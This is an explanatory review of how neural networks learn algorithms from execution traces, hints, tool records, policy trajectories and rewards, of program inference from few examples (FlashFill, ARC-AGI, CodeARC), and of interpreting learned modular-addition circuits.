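A designer can build part of an algorithm into a network's architecture or supply part of it through training examples that record the steps to each answer. In the two simulations described earlier, such records cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 5 for one class of rules and at least 100 for the other. Some records name every subprogram that an expert calls, while others show only what the expert reads and writes. In the extreme case, the model gets no record, writes its own steps, and learns only whether its final answer was right.

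### Traces that name every subprogram

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained an LSTM on full execution traces. For addition, the LSTM works on a scratch pad with four rows (the two numbers, the carries and the answer) and a pointer in each row. To add 96 and 125, a program called ADD first calls ADD1, which adds the digits under the pointers, writes the result and marks any carry. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves the pointers one place to the left, and the cycle repeats until no digits remain.

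At each step the LSTM receives the digits under the pointers, the name of the current program and its arguments. It predicts which program to call next, with which arguments, and whether the current program has finished. Training maximises the probability of the recorded trace:

$$\log P(\text{trace}) = \sum_t \big[\log P(\text{next program}_t) + \log P(\text{arguments}_t) + \log P(\text{finished or not}_t)\big].$$

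The hidden state resets to zero whenever a program begins, and the caller's state is restored when that program ends. The network doesn't have to learn how to divide the task into parts, because the trace already contains that division.

Reed and de Freitas trained a network on 1,216 traces of bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The traces came from lists of 2 to 20 numbers, but the network could sort lists of up to about 60. On longer lists, its pointers took the wrong number of steps in a sweep. An ordinary LSTM trained on the same number of examples failed on lists longer than 25. On lists of 20 numbers, eight traces were almost enough for their network, while the ordinary LSTM needed more than 250 examples.

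The addition network trained on sums of up to 20 digits and added correctly at every length tested, up to 3,000. But an ordinary LSTM also got past 2,000 digits when it received the two numbers side by side, units first, and wrote each digit of the answer immediately. When it had to read all the digits before answering, it barely got past five. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the relevant digits available when they were needed.

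In the original traces, ADD keeps one hidden state while it loops over all the columns, so its behaviour can come to depend on how many columns it has processed. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) removed this weakness by rewriting the traces so that ADD handles one column and then calls itself to handle the rest. Each call starts from a fresh hidden state and takes a small, fixed number of steps, however long the numbers are.

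The bubble-sort networks trained on 100 traces, all of lists with two numbers, and the quicksort networks trained on four, all of lists with five. The non-recursive bubble-sort network correctly sorted two of 30 random lists of three numbers and no lists of eight. The recursive network sorted every test list, up to 90 numbers long. When only the outermost loop was recursive, the network still failed on every list of eight. The non-recursive quicksort network sorted 30% of lists of 20 numbers and none of 70, while the recursive one made no errors.

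Topological sort, which orders the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forward, is a useful comparison because the recursive and non-recursive traces contain the same moves and writes and differ only in where one call ends and the next begins. After training on a single trace of a five-node graph, the recursive network ordered every test graph correctly, up to 70 nodes. The non-recursive network ordered only 2 of 30 correctly, even at five nodes.

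Recursion also made it possible to prove that a trained network is correct on inputs of any size. Each call reads only a few values and lasts only a few steps, so only finitely many sequences of observations can occur within one call. In decimal addition, two digits and an incoming carry can combine in at most 200 ways. Cai, Shin and Song listed all the possible sequences and ran the trained network on a set of problems that produces each of them. If the network takes the right step every time, it is also right on larger inputs, because every longer computation consists of such calls. Their networks for addition, topological sort, quicksort and a variant of bubble sort all passed. The non-recursive addition network also made no errors up to 5,000 digits, but no finite check of this kind could prove it correct. The method also does not work for images or speech, where a single call could receive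 a practically unlimited range of inputs.

### Single instructions

In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) train a network on examples that each show one rule of the algorithm rather than a trace. One such rule is that two 1s in the same position produce a carry. Training the network to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, four for each bit position, although there are more than a million possible input pairs. After training, the network runs in a loop. In each round, it applies every rule that matches the current state, and a rounding step turns its outputs into 0s and 1s, which become the next input. Ten-bit addition needs at most 20 rounds.

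The difficulty is that a real input matches many rules at once, whereas each training example contains only one. Back de Luca and colleagues analyse this with a theory of infinitely wide two-layer networks, for which the average result of training has an exact formula. Each output bit is a weighted sum over the training rules. A rule that matches the input has a positive weight w₁, and a rule that doesn't match has a weight w₀ that is zero or slightly negative. If the correct bit is 1 and u non-matching rules also set that bit, the output is

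$$w_1 + u\,w_0,$$

which is positive as long as u is smaller than w₁/|w₀|. For addition this limit is 4, and u is never more than 1. If the correct bit is 0, no matching rule contributes and the output is zero or negative. The sign is therefore right for every input.

A single trained network varies randomly around this average, so the method trains many networks and averages their outputs. The number of networks required grows with the square of the number of bits. The three researchers trained real networks only on rearranging bits, the simplest of their tasks, and used 50,000 hidden units in each. The guarantee covers one length at a time, so an 11-bit sum requires training new networks with more inputs. The training set also lists every rule, which leaves little of the algorithm to discover.

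### Why hints often fail to help

A hint shows the state of the reference algorithm after a step but does not divide the algorithm into subprograms. In breadth-first search, for example, the hint is the set of nodes reached so far. Mahdavi and colleagues found that removing hints raised a message-passing network's average score on CLRS-30.

Newer results are more mixed. In *FloydNet*, hints improved the scores on six tasks, including depth-first search and matrix-chain order, but not on most of the others. Hints use so much memory that the networks with them had 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hints. On graphs of 160 nodes, the networks without hints did better at breadth-first search, shortest paths and minimum spanning trees. Mohsenvand trained without hints, matched the network's settings to each task, and averaged 97.98% on CLRS-30.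 FloydNet averaged 96.64%, using hints for ten tasks.

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) studied how well networks could perform when trained on answers alone. Networks trained with hints feed their predicted hints into the next step. The researchers kept this pathway in a network trained without hints, and training determined what it carried. They also removed the position labels from tasks whose answers don't depend on position.

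For some tasks they added a second training signal. Any sorting method based on comparisons takes the same steps on the lists (3, 1, 2) and (90, 5, 40), because the order of the items is the same. Let X and X′ be two such lists, let f_t(X, i) be the network's vector for item i after t steps, and let φ be a learned measure of similarity. The extra loss is

$$L_t = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp \varphi\big(f_t(X,i),\, f_t(X',i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp \varphi\big(f_t(X,i),\, f_t(X',j)\big)}.$$

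A contrastive loss is small when each item's vector is more similar to its counterpart's in the other list than to any other item's. Hint-ReLIC, a stronger way of using hints, also trains the network to ignore parts of the input that don't matter at the current step. Here are some of the scores on inputs of 64 items after training on at most 16, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Hints | Hint-ReLIC | No hints | No hints, modified network | Modified network with contrastive loss |
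|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 92.7 | 77.3 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 95.2 | 68.5 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 76.8 | 57.6 | 66.4 | not applicable |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 46.5 | 72.2 | 40.8 | 42.2 | not applicable |

The modified network, trained only on answers, beat ordinary training with hints on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of those tasks are sorting algorithms, which are the same task when the network trains only on answers, so 11 of 15 is a fairer count. Hint-ReLIC still did better than the modified network on 14 of the 17 tasks for which it has a result, by a wide margin on all-pairs shortest paths. With the contrastive loss added, the modified network beat Hint-ReLIC on the four sorting tasks. So training on answers can match ordinary hints, but not always the best use of them. The contrastive loss also adds knowledge that the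 input-output examples don't contain, namely that only the order of the numbers matters in sorting. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had no equally informative pairs of inputs for tasks such as shortest paths.

Hints may not help, partly because they prescribe steps that don't suit the network. Insertion sort makes one comparison at a time, but a graph network can compare many items at once. The version without hints settled almost all its answers in the first few steps. Somebody also has to design the hints for each algorithm, and hints that suit one architecture may not suit another.

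A network can also treat the hints and the answer as two unrelated tasks. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* examines the official CLRS network, which is trained on both. Over 1,000 training steps, the loss on the answers fell quickly, while the loss on the hints hardly moved. The researchers then read out the answer the network would have given at each intermediate step, on 64 lists of 16 numbers. The real algorithm finishes sorting these lists at step 14 or 15, but the network already had the final order for 13 of them at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. It had learned a different way to reach the answer, largely without using the hints.

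Even a network that fits every hint may have learned the wrong rule. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained a recurrent graph network on breadth-first search with 23 seeds. They tested it on chains of up to 64 clusters, each with 16 nodes that all connect to one another. Six of the 23 networks followed the search exactly for a number of steps, then failed by marking nodes as reached long before the search got to them. All six had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs.

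The failures were caused by an input that breadth-first search doesn't need: each node's number of neighbours, which was unusually high in the dense test graphs. High values pushed the hidden state a little further off course at each step. In one network, raising this input from 1.6 to 3.0 on the researchers' scale made the failure occur at step 2 instead of step 48. Setting it to a typical value removed the failures, and so did adding 200 dense graphs to the training set. The failures hadn't appeared on the training graphs because 99% of those graphs were at most five steps deep and the error takes time to build up. On sparse mazes, some of them hundreds of steps deep, all 23 networks were perfect.

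This is a selection failure like the earlier ones. Hints rule out many wrong rules, but only under the conditions the training graphs cover. They are more useful when the network has few ways to depart from the intended algorithm. In the discrete networks described earlier, training with hints produced a perfect breadth-first search with all five seeds, while training without them never did.

### Tool calls and written notes

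Another kind of record shows how an expert uses a tool. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, gave a language model a memory tool with pointers that it could create, move one place left or right, and read. A training record for a sum contains the commands, the tool's replies, short written notes and the digits of the answer. The model learns to predict each symbol in the record except those in the question and the tool's replies.

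The work focuses on state-space models such as Mamba, whose memory stays the same size however much text they read. Without a tool, such a model cannot solve long problems exactly. Everything it writes after reading a problem depends only on the contents of its memory, so if the memory has S possible states, the model can reliably produce at most S different answers. Sums of n-digit numbers have about 10ⁿ possible answers, so the model must fail once 10ⁿ is much larger than S. Writing out its reasoning doesn't help, because that text also depends only on the memory. But a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers has enough states for sums of more than 9,000 digits, so failures at much shorter lengths must have other causes.

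With the tool, Mamba and an LSTM learned addition from records of numbers with at most five digits, then made no errors on numbers with 1,000 digits. Versions without the tool, or with only one tool call, generalised little or not at all to longer inputs. The table gives the largest size at which accuracy was above 5%, with the accuracy at that size in brackets. Training sizes were at most 8 for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, and at most 10 for the other tasks.

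| Task | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long number × 1 digit | 1,000 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 20 (79%) |
| Long number × 2 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 14 (12%) |
| Evaluating a network of logic operations | 1,000 (98%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 12 (49%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |

The transformer trained on the same records but hardly extended them, so a suitable architecture is still needed when training shows the steps. Even the weak Tower of Hanoi results for Mamba and Pythia are the best of ten seeds. Malach and colleagues prove that, with the right tool and records, a simple learner can extend any computable task of this kind to all lengths. However, that learner looks up matching strings in its training data, so the theorem does not cover gradient descent.

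### Policy trajectories

Papazov and colleagues showed their networks even less. They compare their setting to a blackboard lesson in which students see what the teacher writes and where the chalk moves, but not what the teacher is thinking.

The expert is a small program that works on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step it reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and then moves up, down, left or right, or stops. Its policy trajectory records the symbol read, the symbol written and the move at each step t as a triple (x_t, s_t, m_t). With unlimited time, the enumeration learner described earlier can identify any computable function from such records. The new question was whether gradient descent could do the same.

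The network that learns to replace the expert has one matrix A[x], one matrix B[x] and one matrix C[x] for each symbol x. Suppose its memory is the vector h when it reads the symbol x at step t. It then computes

$$h' = A[x]\,h, \qquad \hat s_t = B[x]\,h, \qquad \hat m_t = C[x]\,h,$$

where h′ is its memory for the next step. It writes the symbol with the highest score in ŝ_t and makes the move with the highest score in m̂_t. The earlier parity network, which swaps two numbers whenever it reads a 1, has a memory of this kind. Training compares the scores with the expert's choices. If **1**_s is the vector with a 1 for the symbol s and 0 for every other symbol, the loss over a trajectory of T steps is

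$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\|\hat s_t-\mathbf 1_{s_t}\|^2+\|\hat m_t-\mathbf 1_{m_t}\|^2\Big).$$

Each A[x] starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged, and B and C start at zero. For each task, the researchers trained nine networks with different training lengths and learning-rate schedules.

| Task | Training trajectories | Longest training number | Weights | Longest test number | Networks that passed |
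|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

To pass, a network had to match every write and every move on ten pairs of random numbers and on all pairs of numbers that repeat a single digit, such as 999…9 and 444…4. The second group matters because Price and colleagues had found that the Neural GPU failed on highly regular inputs. All nine binary-addition networks passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits. Passing on two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s requires 50,070,010 correct steps.

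In the tests, the network reads the symbols the expert would read, even if its own previous step was wrong. If the network has to match every step, this is no easier than working alone. When its first step is right, the grid is the same as the expert's, so it reads the same second symbol, and so on. Rounding errors are the one complication, because the tests multiply matrices in a different order from a network that works step by step.

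A few trajectories can be enough because the expert's rules fit in a small table. The decimal-addition expert has 19 internal states and 12 symbols, so its table has at most 228 entries, and every long sum reuses the same entries. But the trajectories alone don't guarantee that the network learns that table. Papazov and colleagues built controllers for binary addition and multiplication that match the expert on every input up to the training length but stop too early on longer ones. These controllers are not much more complicated than the experts. For example, the wrong controller for addition has 14 states, and the expert has 11.

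In a related design whose weights are probabilities, some networks were large enough to contain these wrong controllers. For each of the two binary tasks, five of the six larger networks still passed all the tests. Gradient descent seems to have a helpful inductive bias here, which nobody has explained. The bias doesn't make training easy, since the same design could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

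The network does not need its special form either. Two standard recurrent designs reached 5,000 digits in binary addition after training on 25 trajectories, and 1,000 digits in binary multiplication after training on 100. Like the original, they have a memory that can track the expert's state and a grid that can grow. For contrast, Papazov and colleagues cite transformers that Hou and colleagues (2025) trained on Turing machine traces. These traces also included the machine's internal state, yet the transformers generalized only from 50-digit to 100-digit numbers when multiplying by one- or three-digit numbers, with 97% accuracy.

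An earlier version of the work, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), tested shorter numbers, up to 3,850 digits in binary addition and 180 in decimal multiplication, because longer tests did not fit in the graphics card's memory. Its training sets also included every pair of repeated-digit numbers at the maximum training length, which resemble the hardest tests. The 2026 version drew the longer pairs at random instead of deliberately including these.

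The most ambitious experiment used an expert that can run any Turing machine. The grid contains a coded description of a machine and its input, and the expert carries out the machine's steps. A network with 4,335 weights trained on 75 trajectories covering five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. It matched the expert on 500-symbol inputs for all ten test programs, five of which were not in its training data. The longest test took more than 15 million steps.

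The network's ability to run unseen programs is less surprising than it may sound, because the expert follows the same table of at most 135 entries for every program, so a new program is just a new input. The network has learned to carry out instructions it is given, not to work out an unknown algorithm from examples.

Each of these experiments depends on a hand-designed expert that already solves the problem. The researchers also usually gave the network as many memory dimensions as the expert has states, but matching this number mattered less. For binary addition, networks with 8, 14 and 17 dimensions worked as well as one with 11, but one with 5 did not. A random training set may also miss a rare entry in the expert's table, and then the network has no example of what to do in that case.

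### Steps that the model writes itself

A model that sometimes succeeds can take the place of a hand-built expert. Malach and colleagues generated small code projects with a known kind of bug, then told an existing coding model what the bug was and how to fix it, without scripting its individual commands. They tested the results and kept only the successful attempts that were shorter than average for the size of the project. They then trained Mamba and Pythia models of 1.4 billion weights on records of these attempts, using projects of up to 16 files. Pythia did better on small projects, with a success rate above 90%, but Mamba held up better on projects larger than those in training.

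Reinforcement learning goes further by letting the model learn from its own attempts. The model writes some steps and an answer and receives a reward R, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If π(step_t) is the probability that the model gave to its t-th step, the direction that raises the average reward J is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(\text{step}_t)\Big].$$

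Training that rewards only the final answer makes successful attempts more likely and reinforces every step in them equally, including mistakes that didn't affect the answer. A model that writes nonsense and then guesses the parity of a string earns the reward half the time. But a model that guesses the digits of a five-digit answer succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from.

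Papazov and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, in which a recurrent network moved around a grid and learned from rewards for correct output. For some tasks it worked on much longer inputs, but the researchers had to arrange the training problems carefully by difficulty, and an unmodified standard reinforcement learning method failed on most tasks. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues, 2019) replaced the traces of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter with a library of programs to learn and a test of whether each one had finished correctly. The network found its own sequences of calls by searching ahead, and it did much better when it could also search at test time. The tests on subprograms give the learner more information than a reward for the final answer would, because they mark out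 the parts of the task.

More recent evidence comes from large language models, which can already write out plausible steps before any training with rewards. Malach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues in which the leading models of the time struggled with the Tower of Hanoi as the number of disks grew. That result is hard to interpret because a puzzle with 10 disks needs 1,023 moves, so a model that knows the right procedure and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would still solve it only about 36% of the time. The models tested are also more than a year old.

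A model can also learn to handle longer inputs without any outside reward. According to *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on short sums, had it answer slightly longer ones, trained it on those answers, and repeated this until it reached the length they wanted. With this method, a mistake at one length can become a training target for the next.

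A reward for the final answer adds no information to the input-output pair, because the correct answer determines the reward for every possible output. Two rules that agree on all the training problems earn the same reward, whatever steps the model writes. So if a model trained this way works on longer inputs, its inductive bias must be the reason. Part of that bias comes from applying the same weights at every step, and part may come from worked examples in a language model's earlier training data.

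## Can a model that has seen many programs infer the rule from a few pairs?

A language model trained on millions of programs has learned something about which rules people tend to write. This knowledge can make up for missing examples. The learner that picks the simplest consistent hypothesis applies a cruder version of the same idea by treating short rules as more likely than long ones. Bayes' rule turns such preferences into probabilities.

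### The parity rules again

Let P(h) be the probability of rule h before any examples arrive, called the prior. After the data D, the probability of h, called the posterior, is

$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(h)\,P(D\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(D\mid h')}.$$

If every answer in the data is correct, P(D | h) is 1 when h fits all the pairs and 0 when it doesn't. The data therefore eliminate some rules and leave the relative weights of the others unchanged.

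Three rules in the earlier table fit all seven strings of length 0 to 2: parity, which needs two states, and two shortcuts, which need five each. Suppose the prior halves with every extra state. Parity then has 2³ = 8 times the weight of each shortcut, and its posterior is 8/(8 + 1 + 1) = 0.8. The learner can predict answers for new strings by weighting each rule's answer by its posterior. It predicts 1 for 111 with probability 0.8, and 1 for 100 with probability 0.9, because one of the shortcuts agrees with parity on 100.

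The figure of 0.8 assumes only three candidates. The rule "answer 1 if the string contains exactly one 1" also fits all seven pairs, and it needs only three states. Its weight is 4 on the same scale, so including it lowers parity's posterior to 8/14, or 0.57.

The posterior also depends on the language in which the learner measures simplicity. In Python, parity is `sum(bits)%2`, which has 11 characters. Parity of the first two bits is `sum(bits[:2])%2`, which has 15, and the other shortcut is `sum(bits)%2*(len(bits)<3)`, which has 25. If the prior halves with every character, parity's posterior among the original three rules rises from 0.8 to 0.94 on the same data.

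A learner that considered all 256 ways of assigning 0 or 1 to the eight binary strings of length 3 equally likely would give each string a 1/2 probability of having the answer 1.

### Several programs for one spreadsheet column

Programming by example is the practical version of this problem. A user gives a few inputs with the outputs they want, and the computer writes a program that produces the outputs for the remaining inputs. The best-known product is FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column after the user types an entry or two.

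Suppose a column contains full names, and the user types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace" and "Turing" next to "Alan Turing". At least three short programs fit both pairs. One takes the last word, one takes the second word, and one takes everything after the first space. They agree on every two-word name, so more examples of that kind would not distinguish them.

Given the input "John von Neumann", the three programs return "Neumann", "von" and "von Neumann". An input on which the remaining candidates disagree is called a distinguishing input. The system can ask the user for the right output, and the answer eliminates at least two of the three programs.

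To find such a row, the system can run every candidate on the whole column and look for disagreements. If there are none, any candidate will do, since they all fill in the column identically. If the program must also handle future inputs, the system has to search more widely, for instance over randomly generated names. If two programs always halt and differ on some input, trying every input in turn will eventually find such an input. If they are equivalent, the search never ends, and no general procedure can determine in advance whether they are.

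Some questions to the user can rule out more candidate rules than others. Of the four parity candidates above, only parity outputs 1 on 111, so if the user confirms that output, the other three are ruled out. Asking about 100 could leave three of the four, because only "parity up to length 2, and 0 for anything longer" outputs 0 there.

Users also make typing mistakes, and a learner that treats every pair as correct may discard the right program. Bayes' rule can allow for such mistakes. Suppose each recorded answer is wrong with probability 0.05, and the user enters 0 for 111. Parity's weight falls from 8 to 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, while each of the two original shortcuts has weight 0.95. Parity's posterior drops from 0.8 to 0.17, but later pairs can raise it again.

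*RobustFill* (2017) trained a neural network to write text-editing programs from pairs that may contain noise. Some of the network's mistakes on the FlashFill test set were small. For example, when the task was to turn entries such as "148;#Access;#102;#Excel" into product names joined by hyphens, its program left an extra hyphen at the front.

### Writing the rule down and testing it

In earlier sections, training on the pairs stored the rule in the weights of the parity and addition networks. A language model can instead write a candidate rule as ordinary code, run the code on the pairs, and discard it if any answer is wrong. The model's weights, which hold general knowledge about programs, stay the same.

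This has two advantages over training a network on the pairs. The test is exact, since a program either reproduces every output or doesn't. And a loop written in code runs correctly on a million symbols as well as on ten, whereas language models make mistakes when they carry out long computations themselves. But a wrong program can still pass the test. For example, `sum(bits[:2])%2` passes on all seven parity pairs even though it reads only the first two bits.

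Writing programs and testing them on the given pairs can also approximate Bayes' rule. Suppose a model writes each program h with probability P(h), independently on each attempt. If h fits the pairs, its share of the programs that fit approaches its posterior probability as attempts increase, which is P(h) divided by the total probability of all programs that fit. The system can then run every program that fit on a new input and return the most common output.

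The prior also determines how long the search takes. If the model writes the right program once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of producing it at least once. If the probability is one in a billion, the same chance requires three billion attempts. In practice, the model reads the pairs before it writes, which makes it more likely to produce programs that fit them, and it can revise a failed program after seeing which pairs the program got wrong. The programs that fit all the pairs then no longer follow the original prior exactly.

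### Coloured grids

The most widely used test of inferring a rule from a few pairs is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, released in 2019. Each task shows a few example pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten possible colours. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the tasks build on "Core Knowledge" such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. People take about 30 seconds on average for a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in March 2025.

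*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists 6.5% for o3 at its high reasoning setting. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2.

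ARC Prize's list gives no cost, reasoning setting or method for the 95.8%, so it doesn't show whether the model wrote and tested programs. There is better evidence about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, but that evidence comes from a different test, ARC-AGI-3, made up of small games with no stated rules or goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics in a compact, code-like notation of its own. When it could also run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened.

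Games also let the model choose inputs that help it tell possible rules apart. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, at least when the test software preserved its reasoning between moves.

The methods of some open systems are clearer. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open language model with 176 billion weights. Several agents independently write and test transformation programs, each in its own workspace. A refiner agent then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids. The system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, running offline for 12 hours on four modest graphics cards. Frieder credits a combination of design, inference and training choices, so program writing explains only part of the score.

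Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the competition's private tasks in December 2026. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% a year earlier.

Systems without a large language model have done much worse on ARC-AGI-2:

- Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the example pairs of all the puzzles, including those it had to solve, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle had its own learned vector, which in effect selected the rule. The network scored 44% on the first ARC-AGI and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.
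- Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network at all. Their program searches for short programs that reproduce the grids, guided by hand-written pattern detectors, and keeps an approximate Bayesian distribution over answers. It scored 13.33% and needed 30 seconds of processor time per task.
- A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal.

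Case and Danger's system has a simplicity preference close to the one in the parity example, and it solves about one task in eight. Systems built on language models score much higher, which suggests that knowing which transformations people tend to invent helps much more than preferring simplicity. But the language models are also far larger, use more computation, and in some cases were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect.

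### Hidden functions

Scores on ordinary programming tests are weak evidence of whether a model can infer a rule from a few pairs. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) notes that studies of language models usually describe the desired program in words and use input-output examples less often. GPT-4 scored 67% on the 164 problems in HumanEval, for example, but each problem includes a written description, which can rule out far more programs than a few pairs would.

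*CodeARC* (Teixeira, Wang and Aiken, 2025) tests models on 1,114 hidden functions without giving them a description of any function. The model has to write a program that also works on unseen inputs. It can query the hidden function on inputs of its choice and submit candidate programs to a differential testing oracle, which searches for inputs where the candidate and the hidden function give different outputs. The oracle resembles the teacher in Angluin's exact identification, but it tests only finitely many inputs, so it can miss a rare difference.

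The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions. Training an open model with 8 billion weights on worked examples of the process improved its success rate by up to 31% in relative terms, which would take a model from 20% to about 26%. The best models would probably do far better than 52.7% now, since these results date from March 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 scores were still in single digits.

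Even when they could ask questions, the models of early 2025 failed on nearly half of the functions. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) summarises work by Li and Ellis (2024) in which language models were by default poor at programming by example. Further training on such problems helped as long as the training and test problems came from overlapping distributions.

### Whose rules are they?

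A few example grids don't determine the answer to an ARC task. A 30-by-30 test grid has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible colourings, and for each one, some program reproduces all the examples and outputs that colouring for the test grid. The official answer is the one the puzzle's designer had in mind, so a high score means the solver's prior resembles the designer's.

The selection of tasks makes that resemblance more likely. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* quotes ARC Prize's requirement that at least two people solve each task within two attempts, with nine or ten people trying each one on average. This excludes any puzzle whose intended rule nobody guessed. People still often miss the intended answer. In a separate study of the first ARC-AGI, 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

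The tasks also draw on a limited set of concepts. Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that most tasks in the first version need only one or two reasoning steps, and that their transformations follow statistical patterns solvers can exploit. ARC-AGI-2 was a response to these weaknesses, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still concluded that the leading models' performance depended on how well their knowledge covered the tasks. It also warned of benchmark contamination, meaning that models may have seen similar material in training. That analysis predates the scores above 90%.

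A prior that matches human habits suits spreadsheet users, because their rules also come from people. A preference for simple rules can also help when nobody designed the rule. A second version of Case and Danger's program recovered known differential equations in physics and the life sciences from sparse, noisy measurements. But it's less clear how well such priors would work on a faulty device or a deliberately obscured program, where the right rule may be long and unlike anything in the training text.

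The prior can do harm in such a case, just as a preference for few states does when the true rule is "parity up to length 2, and 0 for anything longer". After the seven pairs, a learner that considers only the original three rules gives this rule a probability of 0.1. The pairs (111, 0) and (100, 0) would correct this, but more examples of length 0 to 2 never would.

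## If the outputs are always right, which algorithm has the network learned?

Insertion sort and merge sort return the same list for every input, so no set of input-output pairs can show which of them produced the answers. Researchers can often tell ordinary programs apart by timing them. Insertion sort needs 499,500 comparisons to sort 1,000 numbers in reverse order, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000. But a network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given length, so its running time is little help in identifying its steps. Researchers have to look at the values inside the network, and preferably change them and see what happens to the answer.

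### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a good test case because a network can be checked on every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and keep the remainder after division by 59. There are only 3,481 such pairs, so it is easy to confirm that a network computes the right function. The networks still reached their answers in different ways.

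Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The "clock" algorithm gets this by adding the angles of the two points. It multiplies their coordinates together, using formulas such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, to find the point for 1.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of half past twelve, and doubling that angle gives 1. This doesn't require multiplying the inputs, and ReLU units can approximate the doubling with absolute values. But the algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

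Each network gives every candidate answer c a score and outputs the one with the highest score. On a single circle with angular spacing w, the scores are

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The clock and pizza formulas both give the correct answer the highest score, unless the extra factor in the pizza formula is 0. The scores can therefore be used to distinguish the two algorithms even when their answers are the same. In a network whose attention gave every position equal weight, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from one circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. This network got 33% of sums right with only one circle and 91% with three. The circles had different spacings, so numbers nearly opposite on one circle were not opposite on another.

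Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the network's attention could depend on its input. Networks with nearly constant attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with ordinary attention mostly learned the clock algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task used circles.

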